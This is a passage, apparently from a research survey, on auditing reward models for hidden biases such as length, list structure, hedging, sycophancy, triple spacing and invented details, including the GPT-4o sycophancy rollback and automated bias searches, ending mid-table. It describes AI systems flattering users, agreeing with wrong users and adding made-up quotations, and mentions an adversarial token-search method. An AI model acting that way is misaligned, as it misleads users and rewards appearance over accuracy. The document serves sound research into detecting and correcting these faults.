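Weak optimisation moves the policy toward whichever group of responses has the higher mean score, but under strong optimisation a few very high scores can dominate. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of the agreeing responses score 0 and 5% score 3, so the agreeing responses average 0.15. A policy that initially agreed 20% of the time would agree 15% of the time with β at 1, but 42% of the time with β at 0.5. The average effect would correctly predict the direction of the change in the first case but not in the second.

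Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then split the prompts by the sign of this difference and ran best-of-n with another model's responses. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where endorsements had scored higher and fell on the others. The two sets of 64 responses weren't rewrites of each other, so they may have differed in length, tone or detail as well as agreement. The measurement is therefore poor evidence that agreement caused the difference in score, but it can still predict the effect of optimisation, because optimisation acts on whole responses.

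### Five attributes compared with human votes

Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, discussed earlier for its method, is the most direct comparison of reward models with people on attributes of this kind. It covers length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. GPT-4o wrote the responses to 100 queries per attribute and made the double rewrites. The queries for length, list structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Those for vagueness were research questions about language processing, and those for sycophancy were generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

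The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were built on Gemma or Llama models. All four were trained on the same preference dataset from the company Skywork, so their results are closer to four measurements of one dataset than to four independent cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges.

The table shows how often the reward models and people chose the version with more of each attribute, and how the skew and miscalibration rates changed after the retraining described below. The changes are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

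| Attribute | Reward models | People | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Vagueness | about 61% | far less often | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
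| Sycophancy | slightly less than people | about 50% | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

On this test, the reward models favoured the agreeable version about as often as people did, if anything slightly less, whereas the LLM judges showed a skew of 75% to 85% towards it. This suggests that developers who replace human labels with a language model's may create a preference for agreement that the human labels would not have produced.

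Some evidence suggests that this can carry over into training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an LLM judge supplying the reward. Telling the judge to value qualities such as supportiveness and empathy produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps than telling it to downplay them. The effect was small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause it. Values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

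Although the overall rates were similar, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. Much of this could be the noise in the human votes described earlier. It is also unclear what the human judges were reacting to. GPT-4o was instructed to make the response "more agreeable with the user" by validating their perspective and mirroring their language, without overdoing it. One of the published examples opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and later mentions "your insightful question", which is praise more than agreement. A reward model that scored agreement higher and compliments lower could get the same skew rate as one whose scores were unaffected by either.

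### Where the preferences came from, and retraining

On average across the five attributes, having more of an attribute correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices on the controlled pairs and at −0.12 with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of this gap in 2,500 examples from the training data. The structured response had won 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the response with jargon had won 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

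They suggest that reward models turn subtle imbalances like these into stronger preferences. The figures for jargon fit a different explanation better. Humans chose jargon in 54.4% of pairs in the training data, but in only 20.9% of the controlled pairs, where rewriting had isolated it. The reward models' rate on the controlled pairs was 47.5%, much closer to the training data. Technical words probably often came with expert content in the training data, and the reward models didn't learn to separate the two. For sycophancy, the correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as on the controlled pairs, so there was little imbalance for a reward model to learn.

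To correct the preferences, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had the attribute and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing response. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per attribute to score the original winner above the altered loser. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary examples. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

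The whole improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness and jargon. On the other three attributes, miscalibration rose by an average of 1.7 points, well within the margin of error. For sycophancy, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models already favoured agreeable responses slightly less than people did, and every new training pair trained them to favour such responses even less. First measuring how often people favour agreeable responses would have shown that sycophancy needed no correction, or a small one in the other direction.

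Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. The skew fell to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively, while the RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

### Hedged answers

A confident tone is the easiest of the three properties to edit, because a fixed phrase can carry the doubt. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right and wrong answers to questions from four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. For a reward model capable of the task, they propose this order:

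right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

The five reward models from the length tests often broke it. When the right answer was hedged, the rate at which they chose it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table shows this drop for each model before and after the researchers removed a "hedging" direction from its internal state, as they had done for length. The last three columns show a second test, described below.

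| Reward model | Accuracy lost to hedging | After correction | Confidence correlation | Half correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

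Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, since a correct answer is more useful when stated plainly. As with length, the penalty is an error when it is large enough to outweigh correctness. Preferring a direct wrong answer to a hedged one is harder to defend, because the hedge warns the reader that the answer may be wrong. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct one only 2.4% of the time. The Allen Institute model did so 62.6% of the time on one dataset, but that was the exception.

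The preference for directness also depended little on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On MMLU questions where the Llama-based Skywork model could do so, it scored the direct version of that answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time, compared with 98.6% on questions it got wrong. After the correction, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%, so the model now tended to score the hedged version higher on questions it got wrong.

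These results all come from a single phrase, which also makes a response seven words longer. A reward model might score "probably" quite differently. But the correction did have some effect on other wording. In 257 cases from RewardBench 2 where it changed which response scored highest, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the old choices at 2.40 out of 10 on average and that of the new ones at 3.29.

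In the second test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each right answer and noted which label scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would score "high" highest on questions where it can pick out the right answer and "low" highest where it can't. The table gives the rank correlation between the highest-scoring label and the model's correctness. Fully removing the confidence directions doubled the correlation for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but cut it by more than half for the two Llama models, whose correlations were highest with half the correction. In the Llama models, these directions evidently encoded both an unearned preference for confidence and some real information about whether the model was right.

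### Agreement with right and wrong users

To test agreement, Fein and colleagues added a sentence such as "I think the answer is Sydney" to the question. They kept only questions for which the reward model scored the right answer highest without this sentence, so uncertainty about the right answer cannot justify any shift towards the user's suggestion.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user | Agreed with a right user |
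|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

The first column should be zero and the second 100%. The Allen Institute model is the clearest case of sycophancy, since it almost always agreed with users who were right and agreed with those who were wrong more than half the time. DeBERTa's result looks more like confusion, because it had ranked the right answer first on all of these questions but did so only about 60% of the time once a user suggested that answer. Adding any sentence to the question may disrupt its ranking. Testing a control sentence that suggests no answer would show how much of the first column is due to this disruption.

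Removing an "agreement" direction didn't work as it had for hedging. Averaged over the four datasets, wrong suggestions overturned 50% of the Allen Institute model's correct judgements, down from 52%, while correct suggestions fixed 28% of its wrong judgements, down from 82%. On mathematics alone, its agreement with wrong users rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrong suggestions overturned 18% of correct judgements, down from 26%, and correct suggestions fixed 26% of wrong ones, down from 44%.

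Fein and colleagues attribute the failure to agreement lying along the same direction in the model's internal state as useful signals. The reason may be that whether agreement should count depends on whether the user is right, whereas a hedging phrase is the same feature wherever it appears, so a model can do without it. Subtracting one fixed direction treats agreement with a correct user and agreement with a mistaken one alike. A better correction would also need to account for correctness, which is hard for a reward model to judge.

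### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of a sycophantic policy is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025, changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, described the withdrawn model as overly flattering or agreeable and attributed this to too much focus on short-term user feedback.

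OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

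If that is right, testing each reward signal separately would not have been enough. Suppose that praising the user loses 0.5 points on the primary signal and gains 1.0 on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, praise costs 0.35 points overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it earns 0.1. At the optimum with β at 0.1, the first mixture cuts the odds of praise to 3% of their original value, and the second multiplies them by 2.7. Neither signal has changed, only the weights. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI published none.)

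Neither post mentions testing the reward signals before the release, whether by controlled rewrites or by other means. OpenAI describes only checks of the finished model. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy and said afterwards that it would add one.

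A probe of the weighted total might have caught the problem, but only with suitable edits and a suitable standard. By OpenAI's account, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and a test that only adds "What a great question!" would miss those behaviours. The standard is harder to choose. If it is which response users prefer at the time, a reward model trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could have a low miscalibration rate and still produce this policy. In its first post, OpenAI proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which a vote on a pair of responses doesn't measure.

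## Searching for biases that nobody has named in advance

Every test so far starts with a person naming an attribute, such as length, bold text or flattery. A reward model could pass all these tests and still favour something that nobody thought to vary. *BiasReducer* notes that methods for correcting a reward model without retraining it also usually require developers to specify the bias in advance.

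Researchers find new biases, often by luck. Fein and colleagues set out to measure known problems such as length and sycophancy, and also found biases related to answer order and the styles of particular language models. Jiang and colleagues noticed the preference for "the hell" because one edit gave an odd result.

Researchers have tried two more deliberate ways of searching. One is to score every possible answer, which is feasible only if the answers are extremely short. The other is to have a language model read scored responses and propose attributes, and then test each proposal with rewrites.

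### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma 2 each scored about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 each scored about 128,000. The tokens include words and word fragments in many languages, pieces of code, emoji and various kinds of blank space. The researchers then sorted the tokens by score. The arbitrary prompt constant doesn't affect the order because all the tokens answer the same prompt.

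The method requires no guess about what a reward model prefers, and it covers every one-token answer, so if "love" ranks first, no other token scores higher. But scoring every two-token answer would take about 66 billion (256,000²) passes through a Gemma-based model for each prompt.

Nine of the ten reward models came from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Their rankings differed even though they had all done well on the same test. For example, one developer had built a 2-billion-parameter model on Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter model on Llama. The Gemma-based model ranked forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, along with "sonder", a recently invented word for realising that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and placed "opportunity"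 and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model's lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of code.

To compare reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The reward models scored more than 7,000 of the site's items, such as "Sliced bread", as answers to a slightly reworded question. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, this means that two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order on average, while a reward model and the visitors agreed on about 65%. Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra"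 first. The visitors weren't a representative sample and also saw pictures, so disagreement with them is weak evidence of a fault in the reward models. The disagreement among the reward models is more concerning, because developers often treat high-ranking models as interchangeable.

Some of this bias comes from the language models on which the reward models are built. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten models on 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with *agency* (individual achievement, as in "success") and *communion* (relationships, as in "friends"). On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On negative questions, the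 pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same settings and preference pairs for both. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more in their experiments. The two base models already differed in the same way before any preference training, so nobody could have found the cause in the preference data, where Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of other biases.

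One can also compare the base models directly by running the formula for the optimal policy backwards. For two language models π₁ and π₂, the reward that would turn the first into the second is

r(x, y) = β · log[π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + c(x)

In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues weighted each token's log-ratio by its average probability under the two models, so that tokens both models were unlikely to write had little influence. They ranked 85,517 tokens by the implied reward for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. "Freedom" ranked first, and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a Markdown symbol.

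### Framing, frequency and words for groups of people

In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. They found many tokens that scored low on both questions, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", that scored high on both. If a reward model treated the questions as opposites, an answer that scored high on one would score low on the other.

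Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with a list that rates words for sentiment from −5 to 5. For the "greatest" question, eight of the ten reward models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. For the "worst" question, only five distinguished more sharply among negative words. The models also agreed less with EloEverything's visitors on the 100 items that people ranked lowest (τ = 0.08) than on the 100 they ranked highest (τ = 0.19). Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may be less sensitive to differences among bad answers because labellers are asked which response is better and never which is worse, an explanation that is plausible but untested. A more certain lesson for an audit is that the search is exhaustive over answers but uses only a small, hand-picked set of prompts.

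Reward models also tend to give common words higher scores. The table shows how many of the ten models did this to a statistically significant degree, before and after adjusting for each word's sentiment.

| Question | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues compare the reward models' preference for common words to people's tendency to like what they have often seen, and think it may come from the base models. The evidence is mixed. Adjusting for sentiment removed most of the effect for "best", so common words may have scored well in that case largely because they were positive. A common word can also be a better answer than an obscure one.

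The most worrying result is that both models from the same developer scored some ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom, among slurs and code fragments. Of the EloEverything items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd with the website's visitors and 6,591st on average with the reward models. A group's name is an odd answer to the question, but it was equally odd for the visitors, so this probably doesn't explain the difference. A separate search, described below, found "Jews" in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. This suggests that one model lowers the score for mentioning the group, whatever the answer implies about it.

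Christian and colleagues think training against harmful responses may cause reward models to penalise words for minorities. If these words appear mostly in rejected responses, a model can learn to penalise them along with the abuse. The same problem has occurred in hate-speech detectors. The researchers couldn't confirm their explanation because developers document their training data poorly. A controlled test could place neutral mentions of different groups in otherwise identical full responses and compare the scores.

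### What one-word answers leave out

A one-word answer has no tone, layout or argument, and it can't correct a user's mistake. The scores of single tokens are also somewhat suspect, for the same reason as the prefix scores discussed earlier. A reward model that ranks "freedom" above "love" may or may not prefer an essay about freedom to one about love.

To look beyond single tokens, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method developed to find text that defeats a chatbot's safety training. It starts from an arbitrary string, uses gradients to pick promising token swaps, and repeats the process to raise the score. They applied it to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model. For the "greatest" question, the best single token had scored 4.6, while the search found "LIFE" and "LOVE" accompanied by double asterisks, which scored 9.4 and 9.0. The search had not been told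 to target formatting, but its results fit the preference for bold text that controlled tests found in other reward models.

When the search was less constrained, it produced text that no sensible policy would write. One answer to "What is the best thing ever?" ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.7. This score reveals an error in the reward model, but the KL penalty would strongly discourage a policy from producing such a sentence.

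Neither study trained a policy. In the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues write that the agency and communion biases carry over into the behaviour of trained language models, but their evidence is the list of tokens with the highest reward scores. The top ten tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based ones. These rankings are a good way to find possible biases, which still need testing on full responses.

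### Proposing attributes and testing them automatically

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy search among attributes of full responses. They audited Skywork-V2-8B and ran a separate search for each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or affirming a conspiracy theory. The separation matters because, as their format results showed, a reward model may have a preference on only one kind of request. For each topic, the search went as follows:

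1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered prompts on the topic, and the reward model scored the answers.
2. Another language model read several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and listed features that were more common at the low end. Wang and colleagues had secretly reversed the scores, so these were really features of the high-scoring answers. The reversal encouraged the model to look for flaws. They also didn't mention reward-model biases, so that it wouldn't just list the known ones. After merging similar proposals, they had up to 64 candidates.
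3. GPT-5 mini rewrote answers to add each candidate attribute while changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the versions with and without the attribute.
5. The best candidates survived, and a language model wrote four variations of each for the next round. Five rounds tested about 320 candidates in total.

An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the reward on average and the judge prefers the version with the attribute in less than half of the pairs, counting a tie as half a win. The second condition provides an outside standard for distinguishing a bias from a mere preference. Without it, the search would mostly find that the reward model favours good answers.

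The two conditions can conflict, so the search favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both. Suppose one attribute raises the reward by 2 and wins 40% of the judge's comparisons, and another raises it by 1 and wins 10%. The search favours both, because the first has the larger reward increase and the second has the lower win rate. A third attribute that raises the reward by 0.5 and wins 45% is worse than each of them on both conditions, so it has a lower priority.

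Wang and colleagues then checked the remaining candidates on new prompts with three rewriters, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They manually removed duplicates and anything they didn't consider undesirable, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. For the final test they used a third set of prompts and required each effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten passed for both the reward model and the judge. One of the seven that failed was ending an answer about code with "Hope this helps!", which raised the reward by about 0.9, but the judge showed no preference either way.

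The table lists the ten, with the range of results across the three rewriters.

| Attribute | Topic | Change in reward | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% |
| Adds short explanations in brackets | The AI's consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% |
| Opens by claiming to be objective "as an AI" | Political opinions | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36–41% |
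| Puts three spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Quotes a named official without a citation | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% |
| Claims to learn continuously | The AI's consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11–12% |
| Calls vigilance responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9–36% |
| Adds a checklist for reporting the behaviour | Unethical requests | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12–33% |
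| Encourages gathering evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11–55% |
| Describes mistakes that lead to getting caught | Unethical requests | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21–57% |

The last two are weaker than the count of ten implies. The rule required edits from two of the three rewriters to meet the reward model condition and edits from two of the three to meet the judge condition, but they didn't have to be the same two. For both attributes, the judge preferred Claude Haiku's edited versions in more than half of the comparisons, and Grok's edits didn't clearly raise the reward, so only GPT-5 mini's edits met both conditions. GPT-5 mini was also the only rewriter in the earlier rounds, so the search favoured attributes that worked with its wording. This is clearer in some of the candidates that failed. Writing long paragraphs in a list of TikTok ideas raised the reward by 6.37 when GPT-5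 mini made the edits, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 when the other two did.

The edits may also have changed more than the named attribute. The version without the attribute was the original response, so only the version with it was rewritten, and the side effects of rewriting don't cancel. Wang and colleagues told the rewriters to leave mistakes alone, and GPT-5 mini rated at least 95% of each rewriter's edits 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else. But all three published originals for the attribute about getting caught are short refusals, such as "I can't help with this." Adding almost any sentence to such a response might raise its score. A placebo edit, such as adding a neutral sentence, would test this.

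### Triple spaces and invented details

The preference for triple spaces is the strangest result and one of the most convincing. All three rewriters gave similar effects, the edit changes no words, and the judge almost never preferred the result. No one is likely to have put it on a list of suspects, and it came out of the search indirectly. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, which led to a candidate about typing errors. The later rounds changed it step by step:

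| Candidate | Change in reward | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The first two candidates lowered the reward, so a search that tested only the initial proposals would have dropped this line. The five-round search kept it because each round discards only some of the candidates with negative effects. Wang and colleagues also compared the five-round search with three-round and one-round searches that tested the same number of candidates. The five-round search seemed to do best, but they ran each version only once.

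The effect of triple spaces depends heavily on the topic. They raised the average reward on 13 of the 20 topics and lowered it on the other 7, with effects ranging from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The mean of the 20 effects is only 0.07, so an audit that mixed the topics equally would have found almost no effect.

A policy might never exploit this preference. With β at 0.1, a bonus of 1.2 multiplies the odds of triple spacing by about 160,000 at the optimum. But if a policy wrote this way once in a trillion responses before training, that would raise the rate only to about once in 6 million, and training might never sample an example. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that policies may not learn some of these biases because such text is too unlikely, and they didn't train a policy to test this.

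The invented quotations matter more in practice. The prompts asked about plausible events that never happened, and the search found that the reward model favoured answers with an unsourced quotation from an official. In one published example, a response about a computer game said it couldn't verify a rumour, and the rewrite added a made-up statement from the game's developer.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was an example of a broader pattern. They wrote a new attribute by hand that called for specific invented details that were false but not obviously so. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, with a margin of 0.51. A gap of 2.52 points corresponds to a 93% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the judge preferred the responses with these details in only 15.6% of pairs. Wang and colleagues speculate that reward models like this one may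 help explain why RLHF can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

This follow-up also illustrates the general problem that a search can find a real effect but describe it too narrowly, or describe something that merely tends to accompany the cause. If Skywork's developers had corrected only the preference for unsourced quotations, the larger preference for invented details might have remained. Someone therefore has to read the pairs, guess at broader and narrower descriptions, and test those too.

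### Biases the search would miss

Wang and colleagues argue that the choice of judge matters little because the biases they found are clearly undesirable to people. Anyone can check this for triple spaces. It is less clear for the advice to see a mental health professional, which some readers would find patronising and others considerate. No independent panel rated the pairs.

The final list also doesn't show what the judge caused the search to discard. If the judge shares the reward model's bias toward an attribute, that attribute wins more than half of the judge's comparisons and fails the second condition. This could happen with agreement, which LLM judges favoured far more often than people did in the earlier comparison with human votes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that both the Skywork model in this audit and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older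 model from the judge's family, were highly susceptible to several of them. *BiasScope* (2026) automatically searched for biases in LLM judges and found them in models of various families and sizes.

Human votes would avoid this problem, but they cost money to collect. He et al., who train an explainer to generate candidate attributes, start from pairs where the reward model and people disagree. Researchers could also use several unrelated judges and keep any attribute that at least one rates as undesirable, though the people checking the list would then have to review more false alarms.

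To estimate how often the first step overlooks a bias, Wang and colleagues planted some. They chose three attributes that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. They used the same model as both the reward model and the judge. Whenever a response had the attribute, they added a bonus b to its reward model score and subtracted b from its judge score. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them.

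The language model often proposed the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't only propose features that separate high scores from low ones. It may list an opening like "Sure" simply because it is noticeable. The results also depended heavily on how common the attribute was. The model proposed it most reliably when a fair share of the answers had it and a fair share didn't, and it can't be expected to propose one that appears in none of them. Later rounds can partly make up for this, as they did with triple spaces, which none of the original answers contained.

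The test is also small, with only ten attempts behind each success rate. Even with ten successes out of ten, the true rate could be as low as 72% within the usual margin of error. Researchers had already studied all three attributes in reward models. Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases, which is fair for conspicuous features like these. The test gives little information about subtle biases or those that the later steps reject.

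Nobody knows how many biases Skywork-V2-8B has, so nobody can calculate what share the search found. Finding nothing in 13 of the 20 topics could mean that the reward model is unbiased there or that the search failed. Repeating the search would give a rough estimate of the total. If two independent runs each found ten biases and five were the same, ecologists' standard method for estimating animal populations would put the total at 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. This assumes that all biases are equally easy to find, but both runs would tend to find the same easy ones, so the true total would probably be higher.

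## Whether local explanations add up to a global account of the reward

The probes in the earlier sections explain one score, one pair of responses or one attribute at a time. A global account that a developer could rely on when training a policy would have to meet four conditions:

- It predicts scores on new responses. Only the differences between responses to the same prompt have to be right, because the prompt constant is arbitrary.
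- It covers the responses that a policy will write once training has changed it.
- It puts a limit on how much of the score it leaves unexplained.
- It still works when several attributes change together.

Existing datasets may not cover the responses a policy produces. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on an attribute as that attribute's coefficient in the best linear prediction of the model's scores from a set of attributes. They point out that these coefficients depend on the dataset as well as the model. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token up to 300 tokens and nothing after that. The coefficient for length is 0.01 on a dataset of answers under 300 tokens, but zero on the responses of a trained policy that always writes more than 300.

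The limit on the unexplained part matters because training can magnify small errors. Let f(x, y) be the score that the account predicts, and suppose that for every response

|r(x, y) − c(x) − f(x, y)| ≤ ε

The predicted gap between two responses to the same prompt is then wrong by at most 2ε. The formula for the optimal policy implies that the predicted odds of one response over the other are wrong by a factor of at most exp(2ε / β). If β is 0.1, this factor is below 3 when ε is 0.05, but it can reach about 22,000 when ε is 0.5. A small average error doesn't limit the factor in this way, because training favours the highest-scoring responses, and these may be the few for which the account is badly wrong.

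### Averaging over many comparisons

Jiang and colleagues use GPT-4o to edit both responses in a comparison along 15 attributes. They combine these local explanations into a *preference flip rate* for each attribute, which is the share of comparisons in which the edit reverses the reward model's preference. They sampled 500 comparisons from each of three datasets, kept those on which three small reward models agreed, and gave all three models the same edited texts. They computed separate flip rates for making the higher-scoring response worse and for making the lower-scoring response better.

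One result supports the method, because the flip rates reflected a known difference in training. Only one of the three reward models had been trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. When GPT-4o worsened the higher-scoring responses from that dataset, this model's preference flipped most often for edits to harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity and neutrality. Its ranking of the 15 attributes barely resembled the rankings of the other two models (Kendall's τ was 0.16 and 0.10).

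The other correlations are less encouraging. Over all datasets and both directions, the published values of τ between two different reward models average 0.60. Between the two directions for the same reward model, they average only 0.23. If an attribute had a fixed weight in a reward model, and GPT-4o's edits were equally strong in both directions, the two rankings for one model should match closely. The three models shared the same edited texts, so the flip rates may reflect GPT-4o's edits at least as much as they reflect the reward models. (Keeping only the comparisons on which the models agreed also makes the models look more alike.)

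A label can also cover opposite edits. The description of "verbosity" includes both how many relevant details a response has and whether it is too long. GPT-4o could therefore make a response worse on this attribute by cutting details or by adding padding, and the flip rate combines both kinds of edit.

To illustrate the averages, Jiang and colleagues pick out representative comparisons. They rank the attributes by how far each edit moved the score in a single comparison, and choose the comparison whose ranking best matches the ranking for the dataset. For the model trained on harmlessness data, one such example was a question about betting on dog fights, which the higher-scoring response avoided answering. Edits that encouraged discussion of dog fights lowered that response's score, as they should, but insulting the user or adding false information raised it. Adding details about how to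 identify a winning dog also raised the score of the other response. This is a useful way to find faults, but an example chosen because it resembles the average can't show how much other comparisons differ from it.

Averages also hide effects that change sign. In the search for unknown biases, triple spaces had an average effect of 0.07 points across 20 topics, but the effect was 2.37 for conspiracy theories and −3.68 for workplace emails. An effect confined to one kind of prompt, like the preference for lists on how-to questions, has a smaller average when the dataset contains a smaller share of those prompts.

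Flip rates leave out even more information than average effects do. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a semifactual edit may have moved the score too little or in the wrong direction, and their method counts both cases as no flip.

Flip rates therefore meet none of the four conditions. Jiang and colleagues don't use the rates from one set of comparisons to predict flips in another, although this would be an easy test. The responses they study come from existing datasets, they don't measure how much of the score the 15 attributes leave unexplained, and each edit targets one attribute. Average effects from double rewriting are more reliable estimates but also fail all four conditions.

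### Training a model to write the explanations

He and colleagues train a language model, which they call an explainer, to read two scored responses and state what the reward model responded to. They call each statement a *mechanism*. An example is "Restates the original equation before solving it." The hope is that the explainer learns enough about the reward model in general to explain new pairs without any further edits. Training has four steps:

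1. GPT-4o writes mechanisms for 4,825 pairs of responses, and a small language model learns to imitate them.
2. The small model writes several sets of candidate mechanisms for each of 4,000 pairs.
3. GPT-5.4-mini makes two edits for each candidate. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower the score.
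4. DPO trains the explainer to favour mechanisms that passed in both directions over those that didn't.

They then tested three mechanisms for each of 300 new pairs, using GPT-5-mini for the edits. The table shows the share of mechanisms that passed in both directions. The last two columns give results for the best of three explainers, which had 4 to 12 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Predefined attributes | GPT-4o's own words | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after DPO |
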